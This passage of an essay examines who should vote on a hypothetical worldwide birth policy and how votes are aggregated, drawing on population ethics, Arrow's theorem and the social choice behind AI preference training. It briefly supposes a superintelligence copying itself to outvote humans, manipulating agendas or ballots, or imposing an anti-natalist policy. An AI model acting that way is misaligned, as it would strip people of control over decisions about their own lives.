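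The two principles agree on who should vote on a worldwide cap on births (option C) but disagree about option V. The cap would bind everyone, so both principles call for a world electorate. Option V threatens nobody, so if subjection means coercion, hardly anyone would be entitled to vote on it, unless taxes paid for the scheme. The all-affected principle would still give a vote to people whose schools might close or whose pensions depend on having enough young workers.

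A world electorate can also be too large. Suppose the system proposed a cap for Nigeria alone. Nigerians make up about 3 percent of the world's people, so a worldwide vote could impose the cap even if every Nigerian opposed it. This is the reverse of Arrhenius's nuclear test example. Goodin's point about random voting would not help, because many foreigners have moral or religious views about other people's families and would vote according to them.

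One remedy is to give people influence in proportion to their stakes, so that a Nigerian woman of 25 would count for far more than a Norwegian man of 80. But measuring the stakes requires another value judgment. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds neither principle satisfactory. He argues that people can't settle who votes without also settling where the decision will apply and which issues are open to decision. On that approach, a worldwide vote would suit only options that apply worldwide.

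*Who Should Decide?* goes further and doubts that any general principle exists. Rejected suitors care a great deal about whom someone marries but get no say. Pupils are subject to their teacher's commands but get no vote on the exam. The chapter suggests that the all-affected principle is a better guide to whose interests deciders should weigh than to who should decide. This distinction is useful for decisions about births, since some of those with the most at stake could not vote even if everyone wanted them to.

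### Counting people or counting countries

Even if every adult may vote, the organizers still have to choose whether to add up individuals or countries. The United Nations puts India's population in 2025 at about 1.464 billion and Luxembourg's at about 680,000. The two countries' weights would be as follows:

| Rule | India | Luxembourg | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 1,464 million | 0.68 million | 2,153 to 1 |
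| One state, one vote | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Penrose's square-root rule | 38,262 | 825 | 46 to 1 |

The seven most populous countries have just over half of the world's people and could outvote everyone else under one person, one vote if they agreed. Under one state, one vote, the 97 smallest members of the UN would be a majority, although they have less than 5 percent of the world's people. Baum compares this second rule with the US Senate, which gives every state two seats because the delegates of 1787 wanted to protect the small states. But counting by state protects only minorities that have a state, so it would not help a religious minority scattered across forty countries, which might care a great deal about a cap on births.

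The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed the square-root rule in 1946 for an assembly in which each country casts all its votes as a block. Suppose *N* people in a country each vote yes or no as if by tossing a fair coin. The chance that one person's vote decides how the country votes is roughly √(2/(π*N*)), which is about 1 in 48,000 for India and 1 in 1,000 for Luxembourg. This chance falls with the square root of the population, so the rule makes a country's weight proportional to that square root. An Indian is about 46 times less likely than a Luxembourger to decide how her country votes, but India's block counts for about 46 times as much, so the two voters have equal influence.

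Real voters do not choose at random, as Penrose's rule assumes, and if a country leans firmly one way, nobody in it has much chance of changing its block vote. The rule also rewards countries for splitting up. If India divided into 28 equally populous countries, their combined weight would be √28, or about 5.3, times India's present weight. If the organizers add up individual ballots across the world, there are no block votes and so nothing for the rule to correct.

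A double majority requires a majority of people and a majority of countries, as Switzerland requires a majority of voters and of cantons to amend its constitution. This makes action harder in a permission vote, because both majorities must approve it, but makes the system harder to stop in a veto vote. A small country that wanted protection from option C would therefore need to know which kind of vote was planned before asking for a double majority.

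### People whom the count would miss

Roughly a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Baum thinks that excluding children may not matter much as long as their parents can vote, because parents care about their children's success, but he notes that young people's values can differ from their elders'. Young and old also have different stakes in a vote on births. A twelve-year-old girl could spend all her reproductive years under a cap that her grandparents voted for and that would never restrict them.

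Many adults would have trouble proving who they are. According to recent World Bank estimates, between 800 and 850 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity. Many are children, and most live in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. If 4 billion people voted and split 52% to 48%, the margin would be 160 million votes, and the adults without papers could easily have changed the result. Organizers could register them by fingerprint or iris scan, but a superintelligence that ran the register could then identify nearly everyone it might later restrict.

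People who live under governments that do not hold free elections may be unable to vote as they wish, even if they have identity papers. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, classed 72 percent of the world's people as living in autocracies in 2024, including autocracies that hold elections. Leaving them out would exclude most of humanity and punish them for what their rulers do, but if they are included, their governments might intimidate them or fake their votes.

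The weighting rule affects how much harm such a government can do. Under one person, one vote, a government that invents 100 million ballots adds all of them to the world total. Under one state, one vote, it can falsify only its own country's single vote, although many small autocracies could each do the same. This may be the best practical argument for counting by country, and it doesn't depend on what is fair to large or small countries.

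### How the result changes the next electorate

A vote on births changes who the future voters will be much more than most votes do. Suppose 60 percent of people approve of option V and 40 percent disapprove. The supporters take the payments and have 1.5 children per couple, while the opponents refuse them and have 3. If all the children survive and keep their parents' views, every 100 people today will be succeeded by 45 supporters and 60 opponents. The opponents will then make up 57 percent of the next generation and can abolish the scheme.

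The supporters could prevent this by voting for option C. With a binding cap of two children per couple, the opponents would stay at 40, and the supporters, still having 1.5 children, would keep a majority of 45 to 40. Children do not follow their parents this closely, so the real effect would be weaker. But a majority would still have some reason to choose the coercive option just to stay a majority, and nobody could tell from the ballots whether that was their motive.

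Goodin argues that a sovereign people may not bind the sovereign peoples who come after it, since the reasons for letting one generation make its own laws also apply to the next. Deciding how many people there will be on each side is a less obvious way of binding them. The next generation could still vote freely, but the previous one would have partly selected its electorate.

Baum describes a case in which humanity might prefer to stay human rather than create technologically enhanced "posthumans". Posthumans may never exist if only humans have standing, but their wish to exist could tip the decision if they have standing too. Whoever chooses the voters therefore largely decides whether posthumans will exist.

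### Future people and the non-identity problem

The Swedish philosopher Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that a policy on births affects future people in a way that gives them a claim to be heard under the all-affected principle. He relies on the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. A large change in policy alters whom people meet and when they conceive, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. Parfit thought it plausible that after three centuries, nobody alive in a community would have been born under the alternative policy.

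Suppose a woman is born in 2326 into a world that has had option V for three centuries. She might wish that her ancestors had chosen option N and left her a livelier city, but under N she would not have existed, and somebody else would be living in that city. If her life is worth living, it is hard to see how choosing V made things worse for her. On Tännsjö's view, choosing V also cannot have harmed the people who would have lived under N, because one cannot affect people who never exist.

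Tännsjö allows a few exceptions. Our children and perhaps a few generations after them matter to us in the ordinary way. Some future people will also exist whichever way a decision goes, at least in the short run. But he thinks that in the longer run, major political decisions almost entirely change who exists. A policy on births would do so sooner than most. His argument also counts against Metzinger's system, which claimed to act in the best interest of future beings by preventing them from existing, because if Tännsjö is right, nobody would exist to benefit.

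Tännsjö thinks there are limits on how we may treat the future. For example, he thinks it is wrong to dump nuclear waste on later generations, even though those who live with the waste owe their existence to the decision to dump it. In his view, this is wrong even though it has no particular victim. If that is so, asking what future people would vote for is the wrong way to discover what we owe the future.

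### Proxies for people who cannot vote

Goodin starts from the opposite premise, that present decisions certainly affect the interests of future people. He calls them "ontologically disenfranchised" because nobody can vote before existing. Since the all-affected principle concerns interests, he thinks other people can sometimes represent those interests, as guardians do for young heirs.

Parents are the obvious guardians for children who already exist, and some reformers would give them extra votes on their children's behalf. Goodin suspects that grandparents would be more impartial. In a vote on births, a couple with three children would have five votes between them, and a childless couple would have two. People who had chosen to have large families would gain influence over whether anyone may have one, and countries with many children, such as Niger, would gain at the expense of countries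 with few, such as Japan.

Guardianship works less well over longer periods, because guardians must know what their wards want and be willing to act on it. Goodin imagines that everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years. After 300 years, or ten generations, a person would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants. Goodin gives 256, but the correct figure helps his argument. Each of these descendants would have 1,024 ancestors in the present generation, none of whom could be expected to feel much special responsibility.

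Goodin therefore prefers duties written into law, perhaps with a Commissioner for the Future to complain when the state violates them. He thinks a majority that ignores the interests of future generations is acting undemocratically. Other theorists have proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future generations. Tännsjö objects that these people would not really be representatives, because their constituents could never hold them to account.

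A commissioner could say useful things about debt or nuclear waste, but it is much less clear what she could say about a choice between N, V and C. Each option would produce different future people, and as long as their lives are worth living, each group would be glad of the option that produced it. Tännsjö gives a case in which one policy leads to 10 billion very happy people and another to 11 billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. Whichever policy we choose, the representatives of the people who come to exist will report that their constituents are satisfied.

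We could instead appoint representatives for everyone who might exist under either policy. If each possible person had one vote, the 11 billion people with barely good lives would outvote the 10 billion with very happy lives, which seems absurd. Weighting votes by stakes avoids this. If a very happy life is worth 100 to the person who lives it and a barely good one is worth 1, the happy group has total stakes of 1,000 billion and the other group has 11 billion. But if the second policy led to 2 trillion barely good lives, that group would have stakes of 2,000 billion and would win. Tännsjö accepts this result but knows many people would not. He thinks it would be better for present voters to look for the morally correct answer.

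### The repugnant conclusion

Looking for the correct answer means asking which populations are better than others. The most familiar ranking, the total view, adds up everyone's welfare. It leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) states this as the claim that, for any two positive welfare levels and any number of people at the higher level, some population with everyone at the lower level is better.

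Rejecting the total view does not get rid of the problem, because one can reach the same conclusion by steps that look harmless. Consider three populations:

- **A** has 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each.
- **A+** has the same 10 billion people with 101 each, and another 1,990 billion people with 1 each.
- **B** has 2,000 billion people with 2 each.

A+ seems better than A, since everyone in A gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has the same number of people, higher average well-being (2 against 1.5) and perfect equality. If both judgments are right, B should be better than A, which means that a population of 2 trillion people with lives barely worth living is better than one of 10 billion people with wonderful lives. This is a version of Parfit's "mere addition paradox", which *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*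 (2019) calls the first of many impossibility results in population ethics.

The obvious step to reject is the first one, on the ground that adding people with poor lives need not be an improvement. Arrhenius set out to show that this isn't enough. *Reconstructing Arrhenius* tabulates six of his impossibility theorems, each of which uses a different set of conditions. The sixth, from *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), proves that no ranking of populations by welfare can satisfy all five of these conditions:

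- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and the people in one are all equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, then that population is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** If enough people go from lives barely worth living to very good lives, this can make up for a slight loss to one other person, however badly off that person is.
- **Non-Elitism.** A slight loss to one person at the top can be worth accepting if it brings enough worse-off people up to the level she drops to.
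- **Weak Non-Sadism.** There is some number of people with bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living, however many.
- **Weak Quality Addition.** Whatever population already exists, adding some group of very happy people is at least as good as adding certain terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Each of the usual rankings of populations fails at least one condition. The total view fails Weak Quality Addition, because enough barely good lives can outweigh any amount of misery. The average view, which ranks populations by average welfare, fails Weak Non-Sadism. If 10 billion people have a welfare of 100, adding 1 billion people at −10 lowers the average to 90, but adding 10 billion people at 1 lowers it to 50.5, so the average view ranks adding the miserable people higher. It also does not fully escape the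 repugnant conclusion. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that if a large enough background population has an average welfare of zero or below, the average view ranks adding a huge number of barely good lives above adding a smaller number of excellent ones.

The theorem is about ranking populations, so it applies even to one person thinking alone, unlike Arrow's theorem, which is about combining many people's rankings. A superintelligence could tell voters what each ranking implies for N, V and C, but it could not find a ranking that meets all five conditions, because none exists. It would have to give one up, and choosing which one is a value judgment of the kind the vote was supposed to settle, so voters cannot avoid that choice by deferring to the system.

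### Which condition to give up

Some rankings may still be better than others. Many philosophers respond by rejecting one of the conditions. Tännsjö, as a total utilitarian, can reject Weak Quality Addition and accept the repugnant conclusion. He would probably be suspicious of option C if the lives it prevented were worth living and did not make other lives much worse.

Knutsson rejects the assumption, made by most of Arrhenius's theorems, that making happy people happier can make up for someone else's suffering. He thinks such trades are immoral and that a satisfactory theory would not allow them, so those theorems don't threaten his view. Metzinger's system could reject the assumption too if it gives absolute priority to avoiding suffering. The theorem therefore doesn't refute anti-natalism, but it does show that the system and most voters might disagree about a single condition, and that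 neither side could prove the other inconsistent.

Another response is to deny that small steps always connect a barely good life to an excellent one. If there is a gap somewhere, then no number of lives below it need add up to a life above it. The drawback is that two lives on either side of the gap might be much alike and still differ enormously in value. Versions of the theorems for choices under risk also block this response, and any real policy on births would be a choice under risk.

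*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) argues that both conclusions can be avoided while keeping the standard axioms of population economics. This need not conflict with Arrhenius, since his theorem rules out only rankings that satisfy all of his conditions together. The standard axioms may leave out one of those conditions that a given voter cares about.

Voters might not need a complete ranking. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* suggests that every plausible ranking might favor the same climate policy, in which case the paradoxes would have no practical effect. Rankings could also agree on some decisions about births. If the system offered free contraception to people who wanted it, and this made families healthier without much changing the number of births, most rankings would favor the offer. But options N, V and C differ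 mainly in how many people they bring into existence, and the rankings differ most on that question.

### Animals and AI systems

The number of humans also affects other animals, since more people usually means more livestock and less wild habitat. Baum warns that an AI system that learned its values only from humans could continue the cruelty of factory farming or make it worse. Animals cannot vote, and people can only guess at their preferences from their behavior or brain activity. A proxy for chickens would also have to decide whether it is good for chickens that so many of them exist, which raises the non-identity problem again. The rules of the vote could still require humans to weigh animals' interests without anyone voting on the animals' behalf.

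AI systems raise the reverse difficulty, because some of them might be able to vote competently. Baum notes that if AI systems ever had a claim to standing, they could be copied until they outnumbered everyone else. A superintelligence opposed to the likely result on option C could make 10 billion copies of itself before the vote. Excluding such systems merely because they would win is comparable, in Baum's view, to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority. But a vote cannot limit a system that can create its own majority. Giving AI systems votes would therefore require capping their numbers first, which would also be a decision about reproduction.

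## How individual votes become one decision

Once people have settled who may vote on births, somebody has to choose an aggregation rule, and that choice can decide the outcome even if nobody changes their mind. Take an electorate that ranks the three options as follows:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | N (no intervention) | V (voluntary incentives) | C (binding cap) |
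| 33% | V | C | N |
| 32% | C | N | V |

Each group could give sensible reasons. The 35 percent want as little interference as possible. The 33 percent want fewer births and would rather pay people than compel them. The 32 percent like a cap because it binds rich and poor alike. They think payments would put pressure mainly on the poor, so they would rather have no policy than option V.

If the organizers put the options to the vote in pairs, N beats V with 67 percent, V beats C with 68 percent, and C beats N with 65 percent. Condorcet described this kind of voting cycle in 1785. Although every voter ranks the options consistently, the majority does not, so whichever option the world adopts, about two thirds of voters would prefer one particular alternative.

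An organizer who holds two votes in a row can therefore get any result by choosing which pair to put first. If V faces C first, V wins and then loses to N. If N faces V first, N wins and then loses to C. If C faces N first, C wins and then loses to V. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so an organizer who wanted a cap would only have to start with N against V, which might look like the natural place to start.

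Other rules produce a winner regardless of the order of votes. N wins under plurality voting because it has the most first choices. N also wins under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates C for having the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to N. The Borda count gives 2 points to a voter's first choice, 1 to the second and none to the third. Per 100 voters, N scores 102, V scores 101 and C scores 97.

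Rules do not always agree like this. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which a different option wins under each of three respectable rules. Even in the running example, N leads the Borda count by only one point per 100 voters, and whoever writes the ballot could overturn that lead by splitting another option into two versions. Suppose the ballot divides V into cash payments and voucher payments, and everyone slightly prefers cash and ranks the two next to each other. With four options worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, cash payments win with 201 points to N's 169. If the ballot instead divides C into a cap with fines and a cap with loss of benefits, and everyone slightly prefers the fines, the cap with fines wins with 197 points.

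Conitzer and colleagues call such near-duplicates "clones". Splitting an option helps it under Borda but can hurt it when only first choices count. In their example, 52 percent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately, each floor gets 26 percent of the vote and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 percent.

### Arrow's theorem

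Condorcet and others studied voting rules one at a time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, the economist Kenneth Arrow started instead from conditions that a good rule might have to meet, and asked which rules met them all. In their modern form, there are five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any consistent rankings the voters might have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
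- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers N to V, the result ranks N above V.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the result's ranking of N against V depends only on how voters rank N against V, and not on where they put C.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that with at least three options and at least two voters, no rule meets all five conditions. Voting on pairs fails social ordering, as the cycle shows. The Borda count fails independence. If the 35 percent moved V from second place to last, C would win with 132 points to N's 102, even though no voter had changed how they ranked N against C.

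The running example also helps show why the theorem holds. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the result ranks that option higher. The whole electorate is decisive by weak Pareto. The other conditions imply that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

Suppose the 35 percent and the 33 percent together are decisive. Both groups prefer V to C, so the result ranks V above C. If it also ranks N above C, the 35 percent have prevailed against everybody else, since only they prefer N to C. If not, N must rank below V, and the 33 percent have prevailed against everybody else, since only they prefer V to N. Either way, one of the two groups has prevailed alone on one pair of options, and by independence it would do so again wherever people ranked the third option.

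A group that can prevail on one pair of options can prevail on every pair. Suppose the 35 percent can get N above C against everyone else's opposition. If they rank N over C over V, and all the others put C above both N and V, then the collective ranking puts N above C. It also puts C above V, because everyone agrees on that, so it must put N above V. This holds however the others rank N against V, so the 35 percent are decisive on that pair too, and similar steps cover the remaining pairs. The 35 percent are thus a decisive group, and repeatedly dividing them in the same way eventually leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

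The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others reply that nobody should demand all five conditions. Arrow himself called the conditions value judgments, and even weak Pareto can be disputed, since Amartya Sen showed that it can conflict with minimal individual rights. The theorem supports Baum's point that a system cannot simply do what humanity wants, since somebody has to choose the voting rule. It does not show that every electorate is in a cycle or that every rule is equally bad.

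### Misleading ballots and long agendas

People may also vote against their real preferences to get a better result. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this is hard to avoid. If a rule picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then unless the rule is a dictatorship, there will be some situation in which a voter does better by submitting a false ranking.

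Under the Borda count in the running example, N wins, which is the worst outcome for the 33 percent who rank V over C over N. If 6 of those 33 falsely put C first and V second, C rises to 103 points, V falls to 95 and N stays at 102. C then wins, and all 33 percent prefer C to N. One false ballot would almost never matter in an electorate of billions, so the practical danger is large-scale false voting organized by a party, a church or a persuasive AI system. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters have less incentive to misreport if they do not know how others will vote, but that there is usually no way to guarantee this.

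Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that agenda control becomes far more powerful when a policy has several adjustable parts. Suppose voters must choose the size of a payment and the age at which it stops, and each voter prefers policies closer to her own ideal combination. Unless the ideals happen to balance so that one policy beats all the others, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, including one that every voter likes less than the starting policy.

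For example, suppose three regions with equal numbers of voters share a budget of $90 billion for option V, and people care only about their own region's share. Each region starts with $30 billion. A majority prefers a split of 45, 45 and 0, because two regions gain. A majority then prefers 60, 0 and 30 to that split, and after that a majority prefers 0, 10 and 80. After three majority votes, the third region has $80 billion, and the other two would prefer the original equal split.

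This assumes that people vote for whichever of the two policies they prefer, without looking ahead to later votes. It also assumes that someone can find the right sequence of proposals, which is hard for a human chairman but might be easy for a superintelligence that knew everyone's preferences. Voters could see that every proposal had won a fair majority and still not notice that the agenda had determined the outcome.

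### Ways out and their costs

The most attractive way out is for people's preferences to share some structure. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles disappear if preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the options can be arranged in a line so that every voter has a favorite position and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The median voter's favorite then beats every other option.

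The obvious way to order the birth options on a line is N, V, C. The 35 percent and the 33 percent fit this order, but the 32 percent prefer both ends to the middle. If they ranked V second instead, V would beat N by 65 to 35 and C by 68 to 32. A different order would not help, because a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options last, and each option here is somebody's last choice. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, makes the same point about Condorcet's original cycle, which has the same three rankings. Public discussion might lead people to see births as a question of more or less intervention, but the 32 percent have a reason not to, and an argument that fairness matters more than the amount of intervention could create a cycle as easily as remove one.

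If people are choosing a single number, single-peakedness is more plausible, and taking the median also discourages false voting. In an example by Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks an AI system's answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others would give it 6. The average is 5. If the critic claims 0 instead, he lowers the average to 4, which is closer to what he wants, but the median is 6 whatever he claims.

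Another way around Arrow's theorem is to drop one of its conditions. Dropping social ordering would allow the count to end without a verdict, but some default would then have to take effect. If the default is N, the world gets N even though 65 percent prefer C. A quota above 68 percent would have the same effect. Most voting rules in use give up independence instead, so adding or removing an option can change which option wins.

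That drawback may be small in ordinary elections. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) measured how far five voting rules depart from Arrow's conditions in 1,070 Scottish local elections. They scored each rule from 0 to 1 on how stable its ranking of the other candidates is when one drops out, and on how well its result respects majority preferences between pairs of candidates. The Borda count most often scored highest on both. In one Renfrewshire ward in 2022, Borda scored 0.93 for stability and 1 for respecting majorities. The single transferable vote, which Scotland uses, scored 0.73 and 0.44, although the same candidate came first under all five rules.

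The Scottish results are weaker evidence for using Borda in a worldwide vote. The voters cast their ballots under a different rule, so they had no reason to misreport their preferences in the ways that Borda rewards. Nobody had chosen the candidates to exploit Borda either, whereas a superintelligence could produce a thousand versions of option V.

Voters could also give each option a score, which provides more information than a ranking. Suppose everyone gives 10 to their favorite and 0 to their last choice, and the V and C supporters give their second choices 5. If the N supporters give V a score of 8, V wins with 610 points per 100 voters to N's 510. If they give V a score of 2, V falls to 400 and N wins, even though no voter's ranking has changed. Arrow left out such information because he thought it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. A woman who would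 be heartbroken to remain childless and a man who is mildly annoyed by crowded trains can each give 10 and 0, and their scores count equally. Voters also have an incentive to exaggerate.

Approval voting is simpler, since each person approves as many options as she likes. But the result depends on where people draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable, which their rankings do not determine. If only the N supporters also approve their second choice, V wins with 68 percent. If only the V supporters do so, C wins with 65 percent, and if only the C supporters do so, N wins with 67 percent.

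Finally, the organizers could use chance. Under "random dictatorship", they would draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice, which would give N a 35 percent chance, V 33 and C 32. Nobody could gain by lying about their first choice. This does not conflict with the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which covers only rules without chance. A "maximal lottery" instead uses the majority margins to set probabilities so that, on average, no other option or lottery would beat it in a majority vote. In the running example, N beats V by 34 points, V beats C by 36 and C beats N by 30, so the maximal lottery gives N a 36 percent chance, V 30 and C 34.

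Lotteries are defensible for small decisions that come up often, because everybody gets their way some of the time. A cap on births is neither small nor frequent. Few people would accept a one-in-three chance of having their family size fixed by law, and those who lost would get little comfort from knowing the draw was fair. Under random dictatorship, even a proposal to end all births could become law if one voter supported it.

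### Counting how much people care

Ordinary voting lets a majority that hardly cares outvote a minority that cares a great deal. The statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl developed quadratic voting to address this. People buy votes, and *v* votes cost *v*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Suppose winning is worth *u* credits to a voter and she thinks each extra vote raises her side's chance of winning by *p*. She maximizes *upv* − *v*², so she buys *up*/2 votes. If everyone has the same *p*, someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes.

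Suppose 60 people mildly favor a cap and buy one vote each, while 40 people who badly want children buy two each. The cap loses by 80 votes to 60, although most people support it. If the number of votes people buy reflects how much the cap matters to them, rejecting it produces the larger total benefit.

If credits cost money, *u* measures willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as on how much people care. At a dollar per credit, a poor woman who can spare $9 gets three votes, while a rich man who spends $1 million gets a thousand. Squaring reduces the advantage of wealth but does not remove it. Income differences worldwide are enormous, so quadratic voting with money would give rich people great influence over poor people's families.

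Organizers could instead give everyone the same number of artificial credits to spread over many questions. A person's votes would then show how much she cares about births compared with the other questions, but not whether she cares more than her neighbor does. If births were the only question, and people could not save credits for later, everyone might as well spend them all on it. Everyone would then have the same number of votes, and a choice between two options would have the same result as an ordinary majority vote.

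Quadratic voting also gives an advantage to people who can vote under several names. A person with 100 credits can buy 10 votes under one name, or 100 votes by spreading the credits across 100 false identities. Conitzer and colleagues list resistance to false names among the properties that matter for voting over the internet. It would be quite important in a worldwide vote, because hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity.

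### Majorities for the reasons but not for the cap

So far, people have voted on what the system should do. They might prefer to vote on reasons or principles and let the system work out what follows. This leads to a different problem, the discursive dilemma. Suppose everyone agrees that a cap is right if and only if two claims are true, that the system's forecast of harm is reliable and that such harm would justify a cap. Three groups of equal size judge as follows:

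| | The forecast is reliable | Such harm would justify a cap | There should be a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two thirds of voters accept each claim, and two thirds reject the cap. Each voter's judgments are consistent, but the majority judgments contradict one another. If the system follows the votes on the two claims, it imposes a cap that most voters oppose. If it follows the vote on the cap, its decision contradicts the majority's judgments on the two claims.

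Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept any consistent set of judgments from each voter, treat all voters equally, decide every claim by the same method using only people's judgments on that claim, and always produce complete and consistent results.

Leaving the forecast to experts and letting the public vote only on values would change the result in this example. If the experts found the forecast reliable and Group 3 believed them, Group 3 would switch to supporting the cap, and two thirds would then be in favor. The experts' finding could be a good reason to change one's mind. But this arrangement gives a lot of power to whoever decides which claims count as factual, especially if the expert is the system that favors the cap.

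Combining numerical judgments can produce a similar contradiction. Conitzer, in *Social Choice for Moral AI*, describes three people who compare environmental harms. They think that a bag of trash is as bad as 2, 1 and 3 gallons of gasoline respectively, and that a gallon is as bad as clearing 100, 300 and 200 square meters of forest. To be consistent, they must think that a bag is as bad as clearing 200, 300 and 600 square meters. The median judgments are 2 gallons per bag and 200 square meters per gallon, which imply 400 square meters per bag, but the median of the three people's own bag-to-forest figures is 300. A system that took the median human view on each of a thousand tradeoffs about births would probably have many such contradictions to resolve.

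### How AI training already combines preferences

AI companies already combine conflicting preferences when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers from a model they prefer. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a single score that predicts these choices. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that someone prefers answer *y* to answer *z* is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))), where *r* is the score. If one answer scores 1 point more than another, the formula predicts that 73 percent of people prefer it.

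The formula treats disagreement as random noise around one shared opinion. When people really disagree, fitting the scores amounts to holding an election. In a paper that grew out of a December 2023 workshop, Conitzer and colleagues therefore argued that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, and choose the voting rule deliberately. For example, they suggested having several people rank the same answers and combining the rankings with an explicit voting rule before training. They also suggested building models of individual people's preferences and letting the models vote.

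In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey later research on what the standard method does. If training has unlimited data and can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative, which is the Borda count. In the running example, 67 percent prefer N to V and 35 percent prefer N to C, so N's Borda score is 67 + 35 = 102.

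Suppose N, V and C are three answers a model could give to a question about births. If people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.027 for N, 0.013 for V and −0.040 for C. A single score per answer cannot represent a cycle, so the reward model predicts that slightly more than half of people prefer N to C, when 65 percent prefer C.

The next stage of training can turn these tiny differences into large ones. In an idealized version, the chance of each answer is proportional to its original chance times *e*^(*βr*), where *β* is the strength of the training. If the three answers start out equally likely and *β* is 100, the trained model answers N about 79 percent of the time, V 21 percent and C about 0.1 percent, even though public opinion was almost evenly split.

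Since the method resembles the Borda count, it is also vulnerable to clones, or near-copies of the same answer. A language model can phrase one answer in hundreds of ways, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that adding near-copies can change the scores of unrelated answers. A corrected method gives less weight to answers that are close to many others, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

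### Ignoring unanimous preferences and losing welfare

More surprisingly, training can override a unanimous preference, which Borda never does. Real reward models have to score answers nobody has compared, so they rely on general features of the answers, and changing one answer's score changes others. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the score is a weighted sum of features, everyone can prefer answer A to answer B while B gets the higher score. Roughly, the model fits the comparisons that most affect its total error, and may get one that has little effect wrong even if everyone agrees on it.

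This can still happen with more flexible reward models. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove it for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of a standard kind. They also show that, under certain assumptions, the problem goes away for the simple weighted sums if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the differences between the answers are all equally large. Even then, the scores can conflict with majority preferences that contain no cycle. These proofs establish that failures are possible but do not measure how often they occur in commercial models.

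Other researchers have asked how much welfare a method can lose because it uses only comparisons. Suppose 60 percent of people value V at 0.51 and N at 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, while 40 percent value V at 0 and N at 1. Most people prefer V, but average welfare is 0.306 under V and 0.70 under N, so choosing V gives people less than half the welfare they would have under N. A method's "distortion" is the worst such ratio consistent with the comparisons.

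Halpern and colleagues report results by Gölz and colleagues about distortion when people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, where *η* measures how sharply choices respond to differences in value. When *η* is large, people nearly always choose the option they like better, even if only slightly, so their choices reveal little about how much they care. The worst-case distortion of the standard method then grows at least as fast as *η*. No method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee distortion lower than about *η*/2, and maximal lotteries achieve this bound.

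Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from a record of each person's preferences instead of a common pool. They assume that how much a person values an outcome is a weighted sum of its features. This lets them look for the behavior that maximizes total welfare while limiting harm to any person or group. They also show that, under this assumption, nobody gains by lying if the system uses random dictatorship or holds a separate vote on each question it will face. Separate votes work here because the questions are independent of one another, unlike the forecast and the cap.

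Their starting point, adding up people's welfare, has some support in a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if society's preferences under risk are rational in the standard sense, and society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem does not specify the weights, and people who disagree about births might well disagree about the weights too.

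It is also hard to check whether a trained system follows such rules. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists 18 unsolved problems in this area and warns that when developers add a fairness condition to training as a penalty, the system may break the condition without anyone noticing.

### What applies to an actual ballot

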